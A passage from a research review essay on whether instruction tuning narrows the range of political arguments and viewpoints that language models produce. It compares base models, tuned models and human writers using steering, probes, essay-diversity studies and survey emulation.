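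Steering worked in these models too. The team asked for statements on nine issues and had GPT-4o rate their slant, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of a politically mixed group of people. The correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 Chat and just under 0.4 for the other two models. The prompts made the answer begin with "I believe that", which already discourages a balanced reply, so the result can't show how well the models' usual balanced answers hold up under steering.

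A follow-up test came closer to showing that the model knows each side's reasons. The researchers gave Llama 2 Chat a neutral list of facts about a nuclear energy law that passed after its training data ended. The model supported the law whether it was steered left or right, but it gave reasons typical of each side. When steered left, it cited climate change and benefits for marginalized communities, and when steered right, it said the country shouldn't depend on Russia and China for energy. The list included the limits on Russian and Chinese fuel imports, so part of the task was to choose among the facts provided. With only 21 essays on the law, this evidence is suggestive at most.

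A viewpoint may also involve more than one direction. In *Persona Perspectives* (2026), Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee told eight chat-tuned models, and no base models, to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They then measured where about 9,500 common words fell along directions such as good–bad and liberal–conservative. In Llama 3.1 8B, words' positions on these two directions had a correlation of just 0.02 without such an instruction. Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" under the liberal instruction (0.75), as were words closer to "conservative" under the conservative instruction (0.79).

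Other associations changed as well. "Collective" was linked with "strong" and "successful" under the liberal instruction but hardly under the conservative one. Kozlowski and colleagues compared these changes with the differences between two simple word models, one trained on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other on conservative ones. The correlation averaged 0.64 across the eight language models. A one-sentence instruction therefore seems to bring up a whole set of associations similar to those in one side's writing.

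This is a problem for probes trained in one setting and used in another. The team trained probes for truth on uncontroversial statements, with no political instruction, then applied them to disputed claims that liberals tend to accept. Without an instruction, the probes classified most of these claims as true. When the model was responding as a conservative, the typical reading fell well below 50 percent. The probes were the same in each case, so the difference came from how the model represented the claims. Moving Tam's probe from the tuned model to the base model is a different kind of change, but it carries a similar risk.

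### What would count as a model of disagreement

These studies show that chat-tuned networks can distinguish left from right and write in the manner of either, but not that they know who holds which argument and why. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, explains that a model that produces two kinds of output must encode the difference somewhere. An accurate probe is therefore unsurprising, and should be compared with a predictor that uses only surface features. The study's best probe scored 0.97, 17 points better than such a predictor.

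Tam doesn't report a comparison of this kind. Democratic and Republican tweets differ in names, slogans and format, so a simple word count might separate them well. If tweets by the same politicians appeared in both the training and test data, recognizing individual writers could also have helped the probe. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) used two other controls for a probe of party associations, shuffled labels and random directions, and both performed near chance. Those controls can rule out that a probe is just fitting noise, but not that it relies only on vocabulary.

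A single axis also can't distinguish between people who hold the same position for different reasons. Suppose a shopkeeper opposes car-free streets because vans couldn't make deliveries, and a resident with limited mobility opposes them because the nearest bus stop is too far away. On an axis from support to opposition, both have the same score. If the city then allows deliveries before ten in the morning, a network with a model of the disagreement should predict that this weakens the shopkeeper's objection but not the resident's.

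Political positions often don't fit on one left–right axis. Hu and colleagues used four instead, for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality, which they class as left-wing, and strong state authority, which they class as right-wing, had a similarity of 0.85 out of 1. In a late layer, the similarity was −0.17. Separate probes for the four axes also generalized better to new kinds of statements than a single left–right probe did. But the four axes only describe positions, and don't show whether the network connects a position with the reasons for it.

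A convincing test would start with short dialogues in which speakers reach the same verdict for different reasons, with names, party words and format matched so that they don't reveal the reason. Researchers would train a probe to identify a speaker's reason on some topics and test it on others. Then they would steer the model along the probe's direction to see whether it changed the argument while keeping the verdict, and whether it chose a reply that answered the new argument. The recognition tests that models failed after one-sided training cover a small part of this, because they measure whether a model can pick the answer that fits a stated principle.

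The same test would have to work in a base model, with probes trained on that model. Kim and colleagues' experiment with the nuclear energy law is the closest existing result, but Llama 2 Chat could have learned some of those arguments in post-training. Running the test on the Olmo 3 checkpoints would help too. If the checkpoint from before midtraining passed, the reasons in the tuned model's balanced answers could have come from ordinary pretraining text. If only the later checkpoints passed, the reasons may have come from the instruction data.

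## Comparison with human writers

A base model is an imperfect standard for judging a tuned one. Its answers may be narrower than what people write, or may vary in ways that people's answers don't. Human writing is another standard, which can show whether a model's essays contain the arguments people make. But most studies that use it test only tuned models, so they can't show whether tuning caused the differences they find.

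### Essays written with a base model and with a tuned one

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested both kinds of model. They hired 38 freelance writers to write argumentative essays of about 300 words on ten topics from a New York Times series for students, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote three essays on different topics: one alone, one with help from GPT-3 (a base model) and one with help from InstructGPT (a version tuned on human feedback). This gave 100 essays for each of the three conditions, ten per topic.

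When a writer pressed the tab key, the software offered five continuations of the essay, which the writer could accept, edit or reject. The writers used the two models about equally. They asked for suggestions about nine times per essay and accepted about 70 percent of them. The models supplied roughly a third of the final text. Both models continued the essays without a chat template, so this experiment avoids the difference in prompts that complicates most comparisons of base and tuned models.

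Padmakumar and He had a GPT-3.5 model summarize each essay as a list of key points, about seven on average. They compared the lists for essays on the same topic using Rouge-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They also counted how many of the key points and five-word phrases in each set of 100 essays were distinct.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
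|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

The InstructGPT group had the lowest share of distinct key points at all four similarity cutoffs tried for counting two points as the same. Its essays were significantly more alike than those in either of the other groups, while the GPT-3 essays did not differ significantly from those written alone. The effect was small. The drop from 79.2 to 73.8 percent means about 37 fewer distinct points out of about 690 key points per group. GPT-3 also falls between the other two groups in every row, so the base model may have narrowed the essays slightly too.

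The narrowing came mainly from the text InstructGPT supplied. The five suggestions it offered at a given moment had an average similarity of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3's. The key points the writers contributed themselves were about equally similar whichever model they used. Essays written with InstructGPT also repeated more wording from the questions. The phrase "on animal welfare when humans" appeared 12 times in them, whereas no five-word phrase appeared more than 7 times in the essays people wrote without a model.

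OpenAI built this version of InstructGPT on a later base model than the GPT-3 in the experiment, so some of the difference could come from pretraining rather than tuning. Padmakumar and He also didn't label the essays' stances. Their results therefore concern the range of points people made, not whether the tuned model made the essays more balanced.

### Invited contributors and five current models

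*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays written entirely by people with essays written entirely by models. The study used 1,039 human essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a New York Times series that ended in 2018, in which several invited contributors answered the same question in short essays. It also used 448 replies, typically about 1,150 words long, commissioned in response to the lead essays of 61 forums in the magazine Boston Review.

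The researchers gave the same questions to tuned models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Another language model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments in a debate substantially overlapped. Two of the researchers also labeled 100 pairs of arguments by hand, and the model's labels matched each researcher's on 93 percent of the pairs.

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The next table shows how many of the nine human writers and five models made each of six arguments.

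| Main argument | Human writers (of 9) | Models asked normally (of 5) | Models asked for diverse essays (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hygiene that prevents disease, but give up the anxious pursuit of sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Improve hand washing, because it saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Social change in the 19th century began the obsession, and advertising sustains it | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Cultures define hygiene differently, which causes misunderstandings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
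| Religious purification is a search for the sacred, not just a neurosis | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Extreme cleanliness is a barrier to human connection | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The team's main measure is the share of arguments that are unique, meaning that no other argument in the group substantially overlaps with them. Because a larger group has more chances of a match, they calculated the share for samples of the same size, m. If a group has n arguments and one of them matches d others, the probability that it has no match in a sample is

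C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The group's score is the average over all its arguments. In the cleanliness debate, two of the nine writers made the same argument. With m set to 5, each of the two counts as C(7, 4)/C(8, 4), or 0.5. If the other seven all made different arguments, the human score would be 8/9, or 89 percent. The five models all made the same argument, so their score is 0.

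Across the New York Times debates, 65.3 percent of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models' arguments. For the Boston Review, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 percent. The gap also appeared in the six most recent forums (84.0 against 35.6 percent), which came out after three of the five models had finished training, so memorized debates don't seem to explain it.

The 3.4 percent figure is based on one representative argument per model in each debate, chosen from several samples, while each human essay counts separately. This can hide variety among a model's samples. If five towns each split 60–40 in favor of car-free streets and each sent one person to represent its majority, all five representatives would agree. The figure is strong evidence that different companies' models tend toward the same typical answer, but it doesn't measure how much one model varies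 between tries.

The human essays also aren't a random sample of opinion. Editors presumably invite contributors who will disagree or who bring unusual expertise. An editor may want a theologian's essay on purification rituals for the ninth slot, but most people asked about cleanliness wouldn't write one.

### Asking for a range of essays

Kim and colleagues also asked each model to write a set of essays in a single response, with one essay for each human contributor, and to vary the arguments as widely as possible. This is closer to what an editor does and, like verbalized sampling, helps the model avoid repeating itself.

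The models' essays became much more varied. The share of unique arguments was 45 percent for the OpenAI model, 53 for MiniMax, 58 for Claude, 63 for DeepSeek and 82 for Gemini. But the added arguments were often not ones that the human contributors had made. Depending on the model, between 48 and 60 percent of the arguments matched something a contributor had written, and a typical model produced only 50 to 55 percent of the distinct human arguments. Gemini's essays were more varied than the human ones but covered only slightly more of the human arguments than the other models' essays did.

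A model asked for diverse essays covered half of the human arguments, which by a rough standard is better than other contributors did. The human score of 65.3 percent means that only about 35 percent of contributors' arguments had a match among up to four other contributors. The comparison is imperfect because the model wrote slightly more essays, and because contributors chosen to disagree will overlap less than people chosen at random.

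A better standard would be a held-out group of human writers, as Yang, Wenger and So (2026) used in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*. They split human responses to three creative tasks into two equal samples and measured how much of the first sample the second covered. The second human sample covered 89 percent of the first on average, while equally large samples from five tuned models covered 35 to 47 percent, depending on the task. None of the tasks involved contested questions, but the same method could be used for debates with enough contributors.

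Models are most likely to miss rare arguments. Together, the five models in *Argument Collapse* recovered 98.1 percent of the arguments that several contributors had made, but only 67.8 percent of those that a single contributor had made. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, found a similar pattern in book reviews. Some models covered nearly the full range of perspectives in readers' reviews, but the rarer perspectives were underrepresented. A model can therefore do fairly well on Overton pluralism and still do badly on distributional pluralism.

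### The same conclusion for the same reasons

Essays with the same conclusion can give different reasons for it. Kim and colleagues measured this in 16 debates where at least three human contributors and all five models had made the same main argument. In these essays, 41.0 percent of the humans' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'. When the models were asked for diverse essays, their figure was 22.9 percent.

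More specific instructions were evidently not enough for the models to produce the range of reasons that people gave. The researchers gave each model a contributor's main argument, tone and anonymized biography, and asked it to write from that person's perspective. When one model wrote as several different contributors, an average of 18.4 percent of its supporting arguments were unique.

The models' reasons also tended to be more general. One contributor cited Hurricane Sandy as evidence of poor investment in flood protection, and another said companies could prevent break-ins with complex passwords and frequent software updates. A MiniMax essay instead described the costs of security failures to the public as "significant externalities". General reasons fit many debates, which may be why different models give the same ones.

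The stance counts from ConflictingQA can't measure this kind of narrowing, because an answer can be labeled "both" whether its reasons are specific or stock.

### Taking a side more weakly

Most essays took a side in the 97 debates in *Argument Collapse* that had clear sides. Only 9.4 percent of the models' essays were neutral or noncommittal, compared with 7.2 percent of the human ones. These models are newer than Llama 2 Chat, but the task probably matters more, since a contribution to a debate is supposed to argue for something. Tuned models therefore default to the balanced form for only some kinds of request.

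The models took sides less firmly than people did. A judge rated 76.1 percent of the human essays as strongly for or against the proposition, compared with 63.4 percent of the models' essays. Asking for diverse essays made the models support the proposition about as often as people did, but raised the share of strong stances only to 66.4 percent. The judge's ratings were fairly rough, since they matched one researcher's labels on 70 percent of a sample of 20 essays.

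The models' shared answer to the cleanliness question shows that an essay can be moderate without covering several sides. The answer sounds balanced because it accepts some hygiene and rejects too much, but that is still one position. It leaves out the history of advertising, the case for stricter hand washing and the religious meaning of washing.

A tuned model's edits can also make people's own writing more neutral. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, report that extensive AI use led to a 70 percent change in essays' stance, from for or against to neutral. They also had several models revise 86 essays that people had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. All the models' revisions moved the essays in the same direction.

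In a related experiment, asking a model to change the tone of people's comments also changed the positions they expressed. For *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2026) collected comments on same-sex marriage and Islam from people in India and the United States, then had GPT-4 rewrite them to be more constructive. One person wrote that same-sex marriage should not be legal in India because it would affect the country's heritage and culture. GPT-4 rewrote the comment to say that legalization "wouldn't necessarily impact India's culture or heritage". When other participants compared the versions, opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam found the original comments closer to their values, while supporters preferred the rewritten ones.

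Neither study tested a base model. GPT-4 may have treated politeness toward a group and support for it as the same thing because of its post-training, or because the two often appear together in pretraining text.

### Evaluators that prefer common arguments

Preference training could produce this kind of narrowing if the scores used in training were higher for common arguments. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators: two reward models trained on human preferences, two general-purpose judging methods, a judge of argument quality and a reward model for creative writing. In 102 debates, they compared essays whose main argument appeared elsewhere in the debate with essays whose main argument was unique.

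All six evaluators favored the common arguments. Among the human essays, the common argument won 59 to 75 percent of debates, depending on the evaluator, and the results for the models' essays were similar. Every preference was statistically significant except the creative-writing model's preference among human essays. The pattern resembles the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues found in annotators' ratings, but it involves whole arguments instead of probable wording.

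A preference for common arguments isn't necessarily a mistake. An argument may be common because it is good or because it answers the question directly. An essay on the search for the sacred in purification rituals doesn't really address whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, so a judge could reasonably mark it down. A fairer test would use common and rare arguments that people of different opinions had rated equally strong.

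The evaluators showed an even stronger preference for the way models write. In 140 debates, the researchers paired human and model essays that made the same main argument. Five of the six evaluators favored the model's essay in at least 89 percent of debates, and two of those five, the general reward models, favored it in every debate. The sixth, the creative-writing model, had no clear preference, favoring the model's essay in 51 percent. Since the main arguments matched, most of this preference must come from the supporting reasons, the structure or the style.

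These results show that training on such scores could push a model toward common arguments, but not that it did so in the five models tested. Tuned models' writing may also have shaped the scores, because reward models usually learn from comparisons between models' answers and may have learned to give higher scores to what tuned models already write.

Kim and colleagues found that current tuned models give a narrower range of arguments than invited contributors, but they tested no base models, so their study can't show that tuning is the cause. Pretraining could have taught every model the same common arguments. Researchers could test this fairly easily with Olmo 3. They could give the base model a debate question followed by a contributor's byline, draw as many essays as there were contributors, and count the unique arguments before and after each training stage. They should use recent forums,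 since a base model might otherwise recite an essay it had memorized.

### Whether people find their own view in an answer

*Argument Collapse* uses a language model to decide whether two arguments are the same. To identify the viewpoints for their coverage score, Poole-Dayan and colleagues instead had participants vote on short statements of opinion written by other participants, and grouped the people who voted alike.

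The eight tuned models scored about 0.4, while an answer that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17 on average, so the models did cover more than one side. When each viewpoint counts in proportion to the number of people who hold it, the models averaged 0.48, and only DeepSeek V3 beat the 0.52 that an answer covering only the largest group's view would have scored.

So by this measure, most of the models represented fewer people than a one-sided answer that fully satisfied the largest group would have. One possible reason is the cutoff of 4 out of 5 for counting a viewpoint as covered. If an answer gave three equally large groups a paragraph each and every group rated it 3.5 (an invented figure), it would score 0. A one-sided answer that one group rated 5 and the others rated 1 would score 0.33. An answer therefore gains nothing by mentioning a view unless it represents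 that view well. Another possible reason, suggested by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, is that ratings may vary more within large groups, making it harder for a model to average 4.

The more politically neutral models tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.41). With only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 36 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of a tradeoff, but it doesn't support the idea that neutral answers cover more views.

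OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on the political questions used for this comparison, yet the study that supplied the neutrality ratings had ranked it the second most slanted model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues explain that a model can seem neutral by giving a single centrist or generic answer that leaves out minority views, while one that presents several views may seem biased when people compare the two. They also reject the share of "both" answers as a benchmark for Overton pluralism, because they consider yes-or-no questions unrealistic.

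The study included no base models. A single base-model answer would probably score near or below 0.17, since such answers usually take one side and are often poorly written. A more interesting test would pool many base-model answers and check whether together they covered viewpoints missing from the tuned models' pooled answers.

### Base models and survey respondents

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of model with human opinion, using survey answers instead of essays. The researchers took 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of Americans. They had three base models continue an interview transcript as the participant, and instructed the tuned versions to answer as one. The models answered each question 100 times in their own words, and a language model matched each answer to one of the survey's four options.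 The researchers repeated this for six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, by adding a line about the participant.

Each model was also asked to estimate directly what percentage of people had chosen each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real survey results and the word overlap between a model's replies to the same question.

| | Distance of replies, base → tuned | Distance of estimates, base → tuned | Word overlap between replies, base → tuned |
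|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.26 → 0.46 | 0.24 → 0.21 | 0.08 → 0.37 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.25 → 0.37 | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.09 → 0.24 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.09 → 0.27 |

The base models' replies were closer to the survey results in every comparison. The tuned models' replies were much more alike, even at a high temperature of 1.5. Length can't explain the greater overlap, because the researchers compared only the first 25 words of each reply. Lake and colleagues' similarity scores lacked this control.

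But the base models weren't especially accurate. Their average distance was about the same as the 0.27 that a model would get by splitting its answers equally among the four options. They did clearly better on a second measure, which treats a neighboring option, such as "somewhat" instead of "very", as a smaller error than a distant one. So their answers fell in roughly the right part of the scale, but the proportions were off.

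The base models' replies showed differences between groups that were about 70 percent as large as the real ones, while the tuned models' replies showed differences about twice the real size. A tuned model that is neutral by default can thus exaggerate a partisan position when asked to take one. A test that only checks whether the model takes the requested side would miss this failure of steerability.

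Jang and colleagues' experiments left open whether a base model can describe how the public divides on an issue, and the estimates help answer this. Two of the three base models gave better estimates than an equal split. They may have memorized the published results, and Olmo 3's midtraining included instruction data, but at least some of this knowledge seems to exist before post-training. Tuning improved those two models' estimates but made their replies less like the public's.

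The base and tuned models received different prompts, as in most such comparisons. When no group was specified, the tuned models were also asked for responses reflecting "the full range of American opinion", which could encourage a compromise within one reply. But the tuned models also did worse for every specified group, and those instructions contained no such request.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, found a similar contrast in ordinary conversation. They had base models write the next message in real Reddit and chatbot conversations, then compared the results with what people had written. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the two sets of text are statistically indistinguishable, while their tuned versions scored substantially lower.

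Kang and colleagues then had base models write several candidate messages and a tuned model choose among them without editing. The chosen messages were nearly as varied as the base models' messages without this selection, and about as close to human writing. Choosing better answers therefore doesn't have to remove much variety, at least in short conversational messages. If the same were true of contested questions, a developer could filter out a base model's irrelevant and incoherent answers without losing the less common positions.
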